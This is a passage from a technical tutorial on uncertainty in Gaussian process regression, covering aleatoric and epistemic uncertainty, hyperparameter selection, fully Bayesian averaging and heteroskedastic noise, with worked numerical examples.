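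### Testing an interval against the wrong target

The last column of the table shows the effect of a common mistake, which is to compare test measurements with intervals that leave out the noise variance. Software often returns the variance of the function value, as the algorithm in *Regression* does, and the user has to add the noise variance to get an interval for a new measurement.

If the user forgets to add the noise variance, then after 100 measurements the 95% interval for the function will contain only 15% of new measurements, even if the model is exactly right. The model will look badly overconfident, and more so the more accurately it has learned the function. Near input 4 in the running example, the mistake would be hard to notice because the interval would still contain 94% of new measurements.

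Scores that use the whole predictive distribution are even more sensitive to which variance is used. One of the scores in *Regression* is the negative logarithm of the probability density at the observed value, where lower is better. After 100 measurements, its average for new measurements is 0.27 with the predictive variance and 48 with the posterior variance.

In simulation studies, the tester knows the true function and can make the opposite mistake of checking the interval for a new measurement against the true function value. At input 0.5, the 95% interval for a new measurement contains the true function value 99.6% of the time, so a correct model would look too cautious.

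### How much one more measurement would tell us

We can also measure epistemic uncertainty by how much a new measurement at $x_*$ would tell us about $f(x_*)$. The entropy of a distribution is the average of the negative log density, and for a Gaussian with variance $V$ it is $\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e V)$. One measurement at $x_*$ reduces the variance of the function value from $v$ to

$$v - \frac{v^2}{v + s_n^2} = \frac{v\, s_n^2}{v + s_n^2}$$

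The drop in entropy is half the logarithm of the ratio of the old variance to the new one:

$$I = \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{v(x_*)}{s_n^2}\right)$$

This quantity is the mutual information between the measurement and the function value. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The mutual information is 0.31 nats at input 0.5 and 1.20 nats at input 4. A measurement at input 0.5 would shrink the standard deviation of the function value there by 27%, and one at input 4 would shrink the standard deviation there by 70%.

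Each further measurement at the same input provides less information. In the repeated-measurement example, the first measurement provides 1.20 nats, the first ten together provide 2.31, and the first hundred provide 3.45. The 101st adds only 0.005 nats.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the same calculation for neural networks. Researchers take the total entropy of a prediction, subtract the average entropy it has when the network's weights are fixed, and call the difference epistemic uncertainty. In the running example, the entropy of the noise is 0.27 nats, and the total entropy is 0.58 nats at input 0.5 and 1.47 nats at input 4.

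For continuous quantities, the entropy of the noise is an odd measure of aleatoric uncertainty because it is negative whenever the noise variance is below about 0.059 and changes if we switch from metres to centimetres. The mutual information is never negative and doesn't depend on the units. Ranking inputs by mutual information gives the same order as ranking them by posterior variance when the noise variance is the same at every input, but the order can be reversed when the noise variance changes with the input.

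### The epistemic part also depends on the noise

More noise in the data increases the epistemic uncertainty because it widens the posterior. In the running example, the posterior variance at input 0.5 is 0.030 without noise, 0.087 with noise variance 0.1 and 0.40 with noise variance 1. Nemani and colleagues derive the split for a linear model and conclude that the noise variance "has nothing to do with the epistemic uncertainty", but this is true only if we hold the posterior distribution of the model's parameters fixed.

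Faulwasser and Molodchyk (2023) point out this dependence in *Wiener Chaos in Kernel Regression* and propose a way to isolate it. Measurement errors pass into the posterior mean through the weights $w$ derived earlier, with variance $s_n^2\, w^T w$. The rest of $v(x_*)$ would remain even if the same weights were applied to exact function values.

Faulwasser and Molodchyk found in numerical experiments that the noise share was never larger than $v(x_*)$, but they left the general relation as an open question. For the standard model, the relation follows from the expected squared error that we used to derive the weights. Separating the noise term in that formula gives

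$$v(x_*) = \text{Var}\left(f(x_*) - w^T f(X)\right) + s_n^2\, w^T w$$

where $f(X)$ is the list of function values at the training inputs. Neither term can be negative, so neither can exceed $v(x_*)$.

| Input | Posterior variance | From noise in the data | From gaps between the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.053 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.00003 | 0.9998 |

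Inputs 0 and 0.5 have the same posterior variance to three decimals, but for different reasons. At input 0, almost all of the variance comes from noise, so repeating the measurement there would remove most of it. At input 4, it comes from the lack of nearby data, so repeating the old measurements would barely reduce it.

Faulwasser and Molodchyk saw both cases in an experiment with a cubic function and noise variance 1. When they measured at only two inputs, ten units apart, taking 25 readings at each reduced the noise share of the variance but left wide error bars between the two inputs. With five inputs spaced 2.5 units apart, less than the length-scale of 3.59, noise accounted for nearly all of the posterior variance, and repeated readings greatly improved the fit.

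The split is still valid, but we should interpret it differently because the noise variance enters the predictive variance twice, through the errors in the old data and through the error in the next measurement. If an engineer replaced the instrument with one whose noise variance was 0.01, the predictive variance at input 0.5 would immediately fall from 0.187 to 0.097. The posterior variance of 0.087 would stay the same until new data were added, because the existing data still contain the old instrument's errors.

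### When the noise term does not measure noise

So far we have treated the noise variance as known. People usually estimate it from the same data as the kernel settings, and the estimate then includes any variation that the function in the model cannot fit.

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to imitate simulations of airflow and car crashes, and in one version they put Gaussian processes on the output. These simulations are deterministic, so the same shape and solver settings always give the same result, but the predictive variance still included a fitted noise variance. Tangsali and colleagues interpret the noise variance as model discrepancy, meaning the typical size of the errors that remain because the network cannot reproduce every feature of the simulation.

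Suppose a program computes $x^2$ exactly, and someone fits the straight-line model from earlier to a very large number of its outputs, at inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best line is flat at 1/3, and its average squared error is 4/45, or about 0.089. The fitted noise variance therefore approaches 0.089, while the posterior variance approaches zero. By the usual labels, all the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, even though the data contain no randomness.

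The resulting 95% interval is 1/3 ± 0.58 everywhere. It contains the program's output at about 96% of the inputs between −1 and 1, so the model would pass an overall coverage test. But all the misses are at inputs beyond ±0.96, where the interval misses the output every time the program is rerun. At input 2, the true value is 4, but the interval is almost as narrow as it is between −1 and 1. A more flexible kernel would remove most of this "irreducible" variance without any new data.

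### Errors that neither part includes

In the $x^2$ example, the noise term at least reflected what the model was missing, but misspecification can also leave both parts unchanged. For example, with the surprising measurements of 5 and −5 discussed earlier, the predictive variance at input 0.5 would still be 0.187.

Surveys often count misspecification as epistemic uncertainty, because better knowledge would reduce it. Nemani and colleagues list the choice of kernel as a source of epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also count uncertainty about the type of model as epistemic, but add that standard methods ignore it by assuming that the right function is among the candidates. Epistemic uncertainty, as these surveys define it, therefore includes more than $v(x_*)$ measures.

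We can include part of the missing uncertainty by considering several kernels and applying the law of total variance again. Suppose that, after seeing the data, we assign probability one half to each of two kernels, the squared exponential and the straight-line kernel. At input 4, their posterior means are 0.01 and 2.33. The average of their posterior variances is 1.52, and the variance between their means adds 1.34, for a total of 2.86. At input 0.5, the variance between the means adds only 0.0006.

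This extra term would often be useful, but it covers only the listed kernels. If the true function has a jump at input 3, neither candidate kernel allows for it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman doubt that a full analysis over possible model classes is feasible in practice.

### Is the distinction sound?

Several recent papers argue that the two labels are confused or even contradictory. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that researchers use two words for too many quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to any of four quantities, which can all differ: the spread of the training data, the spread of the test data, the noise that a fitted model currently predicts, or the uncertainty that would remain after infinitely many observations. In a Gaussian process, $s_n^2$ only estimates the last of these, and the estimate is wrong if, for example,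 $s_n^2 = 0.1$ but the real measurement errors have variance 0.4.

They propose starting from a decision and a loss function instead. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of our best action, and its reducible part is how much we expect new data to lower that loss. If the task is to predict a measurement and the loss is squared error, the expected loss is the predictive variance. Ten more measurements at input 0.5 would lower it by 0.078, and unlimited measurements there would lower it by 0.087, which is the posterior variance. For a correctly specified Gaussian process, their approach gives the usual split, but we must specify how much new data we mean and where it comes from.

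A second criticism is that the parts are entangled in practice. *Position* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, describes experiments on image classifiers in which estimates of aleatoric uncertainty were about as good at detecting unfamiliar inputs as estimates of epistemic uncertainty, although it is the epistemic part that should detect them. This is a serious problem for those classifiers, but it can't happen in a Gaussian process with constant noise, because its aleatoric part is the same at every input.

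*Position* also quotes a remark that the total uncertainty in a linear model's prediction interval is not the sum of an aleatoric part and an estimation part. This is true of the interval's width, which depends on the square root of the total variance. The two variances do add, although noise contributes to both.

Young (2026) makes a more fundamental objection in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proving that the most cited definition of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning can contradict the usual measure of that uncertainty, mutual information. The definition, by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal, describes epistemic uncertainty as what "can be explained away given enough data".

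In Young's example, a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every training example has input 0, where the label is a coin flip unrelated to the bit. At input 1, the label equals the bit. The mutual information between the bit and the label at input 1 stays at 0.69 nats however many training examples we collect, so by that measure all the uncertainty about this label is epistemic. A single observation at input 1 would remove the uncertainty, but by the definition none of it is epistemic, because more of this training data would not reduce it.

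Even a small share of training examples from input 1 would eventually eliminate the uncertainty, but the total number of examples needed is inversely proportional to that share. If one example in 10,000 came from input 1, a few hundred examples would barely reduce the uncertainty.

Young concludes that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on which data we can collect, and divides uncertainty into three kinds. The running example has all three if we can take unlimited measurements at inputs 0 and 1.

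| Input | More measurements at 0 and 1 would remove | Only measurements elsewhere would remove | No measurements would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.057 | 0.030 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.9998 | 0.1 |

Young also describes a Gaussian process in which more data increases the epistemic measure. Two candidate kernels agree wherever the training data lie but have different signal variances at the test input. Before any data arrive, both predict zero there. Data from the training region move the two predictions away from zero by different amounts, so it matters more which kernel is right, but we cannot determine from the same data which one is. This is consistent with the earlier result that $v(x)$ never increases as data arrive, because that result holds for a single kernel with fixed hyperparameters, while Young's measure concerns the choice between two kernels.

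Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already given the best reply to these criticisms when they argued that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute, and that both depend on the chosen inputs, outputs, candidate functions and data source. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss. We normally treat the result as random, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance.

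The same can happen with measurement noise. Suppose that 0.08 of the noise variance of 0.1 comes from changes in room temperature, which nobody records. In a model whose only input is $x$, this variation is noise. If we record the temperature and add it as a second input, the noise variance falls to 0.02, but the model now has to learn the effect of temperature, so the posterior variance starts higher. The labels shift easily even within Nemani and colleagues' classification, which puts "dimension reduction" under aleatoric uncertainty and "missing input features" under epistemic uncertainty, although both can mean leaving out an input that matters.

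This reply works well for Gaussian processes. Once we fix the kernel, the noise variance and the inputs, and allow measurements anywhere, more data can remove all of $v(x_*)$ and none of $s_n^2$. Young accepts that the definition and the measure agree if we allow every possible kind of data, but replies that people who use the definition in practice usually mean more data from the same source. That criticism is fair, so an engineer who can run a machine only at settings 0 and 1 should treat the posterior variance of 0.9998 at setting 4 as permanent, even though it is labelled "reducible".

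## Where do the kernel and noise settings come from, and how much do they change the error bars?

The variances calculated so far use given hyperparameters, but people usually have to estimate these from the data. The tutorial *Gaussian Process Regression for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes two common methods, maximising the marginal likelihood and cross-validation.

### The marginal likelihood

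Under the model, the measurements follow a multivariate Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $C = K + s_n^2 I$. The **marginal likelihood** is the density of this distribution at the observed values. It averages over all the functions that the prior allows, so it depends only on the data and the hyperparameters. Its logarithm is

$$\log p(y) = -\frac{1}{2} y^T C^{-1} y - \frac{1}{2}\log|C| - \frac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

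where $|C|$ is the determinant of $C$. In lecture slides, Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, interprets the term with $y$ as data fit and the term with the determinant as a complexity penalty.

The Cholesky calculation predicts each measurement from the earlier ones. The data-fit term is minus half the sum of the squared prediction errors, with each error measured in standard deviations of its prediction. The determinant in the complexity term is the product of the prediction variances, so less certain predictions lower that term. In the running example, the errors are 0.477 and 0.828 standard deviations and the variances are 1.1 and 0.766. The log marginal likelihood is therefore −0.456 + 0.086 − 1.838 = −2.21.

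The table compares three length-scales, with signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.1. It also shows the results if the two measurements had been 1.0 and −0.5.

| Length-scale | Complexity term | Data fit for 0.5 and 1.0 | Total | Data fit for 1.0 and −0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.10 | −0.57 | −2.50 | −0.57 | −2.50 |
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.46 | −2.21 | −1.18 | −2.93 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −0.68 | −1.94 | −3.68 | −4.94 |

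The complexity term depends only on the inputs and the settings. It favours long length-scales, because each measurement then predicts its neighbour precisely. When that prediction is wrong, as it is for 1.0 and −0.5, the data-fit term becomes much worse, so the short length-scale has the highest total.

Programs use the gradient of this formula to search for its maximum. Williams (2006) points out in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes* that this avoids a grid search. The robot-arm model has 23 hyperparameters, so a grid with ten values for each would have $10^{23}$ points. However, a gradient search can stop at a local maximum, and Williams notes that different maxima correspond to different interpretations of the data.

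### Leaving out one measurement at a time

**Leave-one-out cross-validation** predicts each measurement from all the others and chooses the settings that predict best. This might seem to require $n$ separate fits, but for given settings a single inverse matrix is enough. If we vary only $y_i$, the exponent of the Gaussian density is a parabola whose curvature is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $C^{-1}$. The variance of $y_i$ given the other measurements is the reciprocal of that curvature, and the position of the parabola's peak gives the prediction error:

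$$\sigma_{-i}^2 = \frac{1}{[C^{-1}]_{ii}}, \qquad y_i - \mu_{-i} = \frac{[C^{-1}y]_i}{[C^{-1}]_{ii}}$$

Here $\mu_{-i}$ and $\sigma_{-i}^2$ are the predictive mean and variance for measurement $i$ given all the other measurements. In the running example, both variances are 0.766. Given only the measurement at input 1, the model predicts 0.551 at input 0, which is 0.051 too high. Given only the measurement at input 0, it predicts 0.276 at input 1, which is 0.724 too low.

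The usual score is the sum of the log densities of the left-out measurements. Squared error is simpler, but as Williams notes, it ignores the predictive variances and can't determine the overall scale of the kernel. Multiplying the signal and noise variances by 100 leaves every prediction the same but makes every error bar ten times as wide.

The log marginal likelihood is also a sum of log prediction densities, but each measurement is predicted only from the earlier ones. According to Williams, the marginal likelihood is the probability of the data if the model's assumptions hold, while the leave-one-out score estimates predictive performance whether or not they hold. He therefore expects cross-validation to be more robust to misspecification. On the robot-arm data, the two methods had similar accuracy and log scores, and maximising the marginal likelihood was quicker.

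### How the observed values reach the variance

The observed values affect the posterior variance only through the fitted hyperparameters. *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction* (2024) calls the variance's dependence on the observed values "obviously desirable".

The simplest approach keeps the length-scale and the ratio of noise to signal fixed, and fits only a common factor that multiplies the signal and noise variances. The factor with the highest marginal likelihood is $y^T C^{-1} y / n$. For the measurements 0.5 and 1.0, this factor is 0.456, so the posterior variance falls from 0.087 to 0.040 at input 0.5 and from 1.00 to 0.456 at input 4. For the surprising measurements 5 and −5, the factor is 50.7, and the posterior variances at the same two inputs become 4.4 and 50.7.

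The fitted model therefore does react to the surprise, but its error bars become 7.1 times as wide at every input.

The leave-one-out version of this rule divides each error by its predicted standard deviation and chooses the factor that makes the average square of these ratios equal to 1. For the measurements 0.5 and 1.0, that factor is 0.344, so the error bars are 13% narrower than with the marginal likelihood. With only two measurements, neither estimate is very reliable.

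### The same scatter as signal or as noise

In *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams show how strongly the fitted noise depends on the length-scale. They generated data from a Gaussian process with length-scale 1, signal standard deviation 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1, then fixed the length-scale at a wrong value and fitted the other two settings by maximising the marginal likelihood.

| Length-scale | Signal standard deviation | Noise standard deviation |
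|---|---|---|
| 0.3, fixed | 1.08 | 0.00005 |
| 1, true value | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3, fixed | 1.16 | 0.89 |

Two of the data points lie close together near input 2.5 but have different values. Under the true settings, the function has nearly the same value at both inputs, and the difference is measurement error. With length-scale 0.3, the function can change quickly enough to pass through both points, so the fitted noise is almost zero. With length-scale 3, the function changes too slowly to follow the data's real rises and falls, so the fitted noise includes these as well as the measurement error.

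The short length-scale makes the error bars very narrow at the data points and very wide between them. Half a unit from a single isolated measurement, the standard deviation of the function value is 1.05, or 97% of its prior value, compared with 0.48 under the true settings. At a measured input, the model predicts that a repeat reading would agree with the first to about four decimal places. Real repeat readings would differ by about 0.14, so fewer than one in 1,000 would fall inside the 95% interval.

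With the long length-scale, each prediction averages many measurements, so $v(x)$ varies little between the data points and rises slowly beyond them. The interval for a new measurement can't be narrower than ±1.74, although ±0.20 would cover the real noise.

In this demonstration the marginal likelihood is clearly higher for the true settings, but with little data it may be the same for different settings. In the running example, the two sets of settings below both reach the highest marginal likelihood possible with this kernel.

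| | All signal | Constant signal plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| Length-scale | 1.50 | infinite |
| Signal variance | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Noise variance | 0 | 0.125 |
| Log marginal likelihood | −1.86 | −1.86 |
| Posterior mean and variance at 0.5 | 0.79 and 0.004 | 0.67 and 0.056 |
| Posterior mean and variance at 4 | 0.20 and 0.603 | 0.67 and 0.056 |

Between the measurements, the all-signal settings give a much smaller variance than the constant function, but at input 4 their variance is eleven times larger. A range of settings with noise variances between 0 and 0.125 fits equally well, so the settings an optimiser finds would depend on where it starts.

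The same trade-off can cause trouble when people take the noise variance from outside the model. Skorna, Gottfried and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Free Energy Calculations by Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Inference*, used molecular simulations to estimate how the free energy of a short protein fragment changes as it approaches a cell-like membrane. When they fixed the noise at the level implied by the simulation statistics, the best length-scale was 0.10 nanometres and the typical error was 9.20 kilojoules per mole. Fitting the noise as well raised the length-scale to 0.48 nanometres and reduced the error to 1.59 kilojoules per mole. The fitted noise was larger than the simulation statistics implied, and they interpret it as including the mismatch between model and data.

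### What a wrong noise level does to the intervals

A wrong noise variance has the largest effect where measurements are dense. $v(x)$ is close to zero there, so the interval for a new measurement depends almost entirely on the noise. If the true noise standard deviation is twice the assumed one, a nominal 95% interval extends 0.98 true standard deviations each way and contains 67% of new measurements. If it is half the assumed one, the interval contains 99.99% of them.

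If the true noise standard deviation in the running example is twice the assumed value, the noise variance is 0.4 instead of 0.1. The 95% interval would then contain 71% of new measurements at input 0.5 but 92% at input 4, where most of the variance comes from uncertainty about the function. Good coverage far from the data is therefore only weak evidence that the noise level is right.

More data does not correct the error bars if the noise variance stays fixed at the wrong value. After 100 measurements at one input, the model would give the function value a standard deviation of 0.032, but the actual error would typically be 0.063. The interval for the function would contain the true value only 67% of the time.

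Repeated readings make the noise easy to estimate, however. With 100 readings at one input, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 7%, which changes the coverage of the interval for a new measurement by less than two percentage points. Noise is much harder to estimate when the measurements are so far apart that noise and real changes in the function look alike.

### Does the choice of criterion matter?

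Petit, Bect and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter selection in Gaussian process interpolation*, found no consensus in earlier comparisons of maximum likelihood and cross-validation. They tested several criteria on 48 noise-free problems with Matérn kernels. Maximum likelihood ranked best overall, but the choice of smoothness $\nu$ often mattered more than the criterion.

They also report the coverage of 95% intervals for one of these problems, an electronic filter with six design variables. Each number in the table is an average over 100 random sets of 60 simulations. The leave-one-out column uses the log density score.

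| Smoothness ν | Coverage, maximum likelihood | Coverage, leave-one-out | Mean squared error, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99.3% | 92.9% | 0.0256 |
| 5/2 | 96.5% | 89.8% | 0.000017 |
| Infinite (squared exponential) | 76.3% | 71.5% | 0.000049 |
| Chosen from the data | 96.3% | 83.8% | 0.000017 |

With maximum likelihood, changing $\nu$ from 5/2 to infinity, which gives the squared exponential kernel, lowers the coverage by 20 percentage points. The squared exponential predictions are still quite accurate, but their error bars are much too narrow. The roughest kernel has the highest coverage because its intervals are extremely wide, even though its mean squared error is about 1,500 times that of $\nu = 5/2$.

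*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) repeats the conclusion that the kernel family often matters more than the criterion. This is fair for accuracy, but the criterion still greatly affected the filter's error bars. When $\nu$ was chosen from the data, coverage was 12.5 percentage points lower with leave-one-out than with maximum likelihood.

Skorna and colleagues instead preferred the leave-one-out criterion to the marginal likelihood for their noisy simulation data. The two gave similar posterior means, but the leave-one-out error bars followed the actual errors more closely as the amount of data changed. With the marginal likelihood, the predicted uncertainty increased as they added data.

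Williams's argument about robustness could explain this, because the noise model of Skorna and colleagues ignored correlations in the simulation data. But the filter problem is evidence against a general rule, because leave-one-out had the lower coverage there even though the squared exponential kernel was clearly unsuitable. Neither criterion is reliably better for error bars, so it makes sense to try both and compare their intervals on data not used for fitting.

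### Averaging over the settings

Both criteria normally end with one best setting, which the user then treats as known. This plug-in approach ignores uncertainty about the hyperparameters. A **fully Bayesian** treatment gives the hyperparameters a prior distribution, multiplies it by the marginal likelihood to get their posterior, and averages the predictions over that posterior. Writing $\theta$ for the hyperparameters, we can apply the law of total variance as we did for two candidate kernels:

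$$\text{Var}(f(x_*) \mid \text{data}) = E_\theta\left[v_\theta(x_*)\right] + \text{Var}_\theta\left[m_\theta(x_*)\right]$$

When we average predictions over several settings, the total variance is the mean of their variances plus the variance of their means. If we give probability one half to each of the two equally good settings in the running example, the mean of the variances at input 4 is 0.329 and the variance of the means is 0.054, for a total of 0.384. Using only the constant function would have given a variance of 0.056.

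*The cosmic tetrarchy* (2026), which applies Gaussian processes to cosmological distances, says this averaging makes error bars larger. It usually does, but the formula only guarantees a variance at least as large as the average of the separate variances. For example, using only the all-signal settings would give 0.603, and averaging would reduce this to 0.384.

The average of several Gaussian distributions is generally not Gaussian, so ±1.96 standard deviations is no longer an exact 95% interval. In this example it would run from −0.78 to 1.65, while the middle 95% of the averaged distribution runs from −1.08 to 1.48. Lalchand and Rasmussen (2019), in *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression*, instead draw many values from the averaged distribution and use their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

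The posterior of the hyperparameters has no exact formula, so Lalchand and Rasmussen compared two approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws many settings in proportion to their posterior probability, using the gradient to move efficiently between them. Variational inference, which is less exact, fits a Gaussian to the posterior of the log hyperparameters. The table compares Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with the single best setting on four datasets. The log score is the average negative log density of the test data, and lower is better for both measures.

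| Dataset | Error, best setting | Error, averaged | Log score, best setting | Log score, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 4.23 | 2.37 | 3.03 | 2.53 |
| Airline passengers | 21.08 | 16.47 | 4.62 | 4.31 |
| Concrete | 6.12 | 5.47 | 3.19 | 3.06 |
| Wine | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Averaging over settings helped most on the carbon dioxide and airline passenger data, two time series in which the model had to predict beyond the training period. On the carbon dioxide data, the averaged intervals contained the later observations, while the best single setting gave intervals that were too narrow. Averaging made almost no difference on the wine data, which are nearly linear.

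The log score measures both accuracy and the quality of the error bars, and Lalchand and Rasmussen do not report coverage, so part of the gain may come from more accurate mean predictions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the more exact approximation, did not always score better. On the carbon dioxide data, variational inference scored about 2.0, which was clearly better.

Skorna and colleagues found that, across 100 combinations of simulation length and number of measured positions, using the single best setting gave standard deviations about 18% smaller than averaging over settings did. If the averaged error bars were right, narrowing a 95% interval by 18% would reduce its coverage to about 89%. A Gaussian process with settings fixed in advance did worse, since its average standard deviation stayed between 8.3 and 9.2 kilojoules per mole regardless of how much data it had.

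But averaging did not make the error bars reliable when data were scarce. In a second experiment, with a different molecule and simulation method, Skorna and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between predicted uncertainty and actual error. With only 1% of the simulation data, though, the average predicted standard deviation was 3.56 and the typical error was 10.77, so the error bars were about three times too narrow, although they correctly showed that the prediction was worse than with more data.

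The choice of prior for the hyperparameters can also matter. *Influence of Prior Distributions on Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Inference* (2025) lists having to make this choice as a key limitation of the fully Bayesian approach. Skorna and colleagues tried four priors for the length-scale on a small part of their protein data. Three fairly broad priors gave nearly the same result, with an average standard deviation of 4.7 to 4.9 and a typical error of about 17.9. A narrow prior centred on 0.5 nanometres, close to the length-scale found with all the data, raised the standard deviation to 11.9 but also raised the error to 30.0.

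Averaging also takes more computing time, because each setting needs its own matrix factorisation. In *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024), a fully Bayesian Gaussian process took between 5.5 and 12 times as long as maximum likelihood on three datasets. The smallest difference in running time was between 22 seconds for maximum likelihood and about four and a half minutes for the fully Bayesian process.

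This extra time is most worthwhile when the data leave the settings uncertain. Neal wrote in *Monte Carlo Implementation of Gaussian Process Models for Bayesian Regression and Classification* that the two approaches often give similar results, but that the fully Bayesian one may be more robust for elaborate models. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) similarly says that the fully Bayesian approach is likely to give better-calibrated intervals mainly when there are few measurements or many inputs.

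## What happens when the noise varies or contains outliers?

Averaging over the hyperparameters does not help if the noise model is wrong. So far, we have assumed that every measurement error comes from the same Gaussian distribution. But real instruments can be less precise in some conditions than in others, and they occasionally return a value unrelated to the function.

### One noise variance for two regions

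Suppose measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 in one half of the input range and 0.4 in the other, so the noise variances are 0.04 and 0.16. If we have enough data to know the function almost exactly, a single fitted noise variance will approach their average, 0.1, because maximum likelihood matches it to the average squared residual.

| Region | Correct 95% interval | Interval with one noise variance | Actual coverage |
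|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet half | ±0.39 | ±0.62 | 99.8% |
| Noisy half | ±0.78 | ±0.62 | 88% |
| Both halves | | ±0.62 | 94% |

The overall coverage of 94% looks fine, but about 98% of the misses are in the noisy half, where the interval fails more than twice as often as it should.

Statisticians call noise like this **heteroskedastic**. If we know the noise variance $s_n^2(x)$ at every input, the exact formulas need only one change. We replace $s_n^2 I$ with a diagonal matrix $N$ that contains the noise variance of each measurement:

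$$m(x_*) = k_*^T (K + N)^{-1} y, \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^T (K + N)^{-1} k_*$$

The variance of a new measurement is then $v(x_*) + s_n^2(x_*)$. In the running example, let the noise variance be 0.04 at input 0 and 0.16 at input 1. The weights for predicting the function at input 0.5 change from 0.517 each to 0.58 and 0.46, so the more precise measurement gets more weight. The posterior variance changes from 0.087 at both measured inputs to 0.038 at input 0 and 0.128 at input 1.

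### Learning the noise function

We rarely know $s_n^2(x)$ in advance. In 1998, Paul Goldberg, Christopher Williams and Christopher Bishop proposed modeling it with a second Gaussian process. *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations* (2025) models the logarithm of the noise variance with this process, which guarantees that the variance is positive. The second process's prior mean is the average log noise variance, and the estimated noise returns to that level far from the data.

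For a given noise function, the posterior of $f$ is still Gaussian. But the noise function is unknown, and there is no exact formula for averaging over all possible noise functions. *Vecchia approximated Bayesian heteroskedastic Gaussian processes* (2025) describes several faster substitutes. In 2007, for example, Kersting and colleagues estimated the noise levels from the residuals of a preliminary Gaussian process, although the resulting noise function was not smooth.

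Another option, also described in *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026), is to fit a curve to the logarithms of the squared residuals. This needs a correction because the average log of a squared Gaussian error is 1.27 below the log of the error's variance. Without the correction, the estimated noise variance would be 28% of the true one, and a 95% interval based on it would contain about 70% of new measurements.

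### Repeated measurements

Repeated measurements at the same input, called replicates, make the noise much easier to estimate and the computation faster. *Adaptive Replication Strategies in Trust-Region-Based Bayesian Optimization of Stochastic Functions* (2025) shows that we can replace the readings at each input with their average even when the noise varies between inputs. The covariance matrix then needs one row per distinct input instead of one per reading. With 20 readings at each of 100 inputs, factorising it takes about 8,000 times fewer operations. The predictions are the same as with the full set of readings (*Active Learning for Data-Efficient Calibration of Stochastic Simulation Models*, 2026).

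**Stochastic kriging**, which Ankenman and colleagues introduced in 2010 for simulations with random output, estimates the noise variance at each input from the scatter of its replicates. According to *Vecchia approximated Bayesian heteroskedastic Gaussian processes*, the method needs at least ten replicates at every input. The estimated variance is typically off by 47% even with ten replicates, and by 100% with three.

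Mickaël Binois, Robert Gramacy and Mike Ludkovski instead treat the noise variance as an unknown function and estimate it together with the mean, so inputs with similar noise can share information. *Staying on Track* (2025) notes that this method still assumes that replicates follow a Gaussian distribution. If the replicates are strongly skewed, an alternative is to model chosen quantiles of the output directly.

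Existing heteroskedastic methods work well for small datasets or those with many replicates, but *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* finds that they do not scale efficiently to detailed maps with complex noise.

### When the mean and the noise compete for the same residuals

Without replicates, a flexible mean function and a flexible noise function can each explain the same scatter. The mean can pass through every data point, leaving no noise, or it can stay flat while the noise function accounts for all the variation.

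Maximum likelihood does not work well when each measurement can have its own noise variance. If the mean misses a measurement by $e$, the measurement's density is highest when its noise variance is $e^2$, and that maximum density is $0.24/|e|$. This is 2.4 for a miss of 0.1 and 242 for a miss of 0.001. The likelihood therefore has no upper limit, since moving the mean closer to a data point and reducing the noise variance there can always increase it.

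In *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with two neural networks, one for the mean and one for the precision (the reciprocal of the noise variance). They added a complexity penalty to each network and proved, for an idealised version with smooth functions, that both penalties are necessary. With a penalty on the mean alone, even a stiff curve crosses some data points, and the estimated noise variance can shrink to zero there.

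As the penalties varied, the fits changed abruptly between overfitting, underfitting and a fairly narrow region where both functions were reasonable. For some penalties, networks with different random starting values gave quite different fits.

Wong-Toi and colleagues recommend searching along a single line through the possible penalties, which their theory suggests should cross the good region. On five of six datasets, this gave better noise estimates than an earlier method that reweights the likelihood. The results for the mean were mixed. The mean squared error was 0.11 on the concrete data, compared with 0.55 for the earlier method, but 1.22 on the housing data, compared with 0.32. The housing outputs were standardised, so always predicting their average would give an error of about 1, and the search seems to have chosen a nearly useless mean.

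The result matters for Gaussian processes because Wong-Toi and colleagues show that a penalty on a function's slope is equivalent to a Gaussian process prior on that function. In a heteroskedastic Gaussian process, the priors on the mean and on the log noise act as the two penalties. How the model divides the scatter between the mean and the noise therefore depends on two sets of kernel settings, which are hard to determine from the data.

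Replicates reduce the ambiguity. If two readings at the same input are 0.4 and 0.6, no function can pass through both. The best mean is 0.5, and the best noise variance is 0.01 instead of zero.

### One bad measurement

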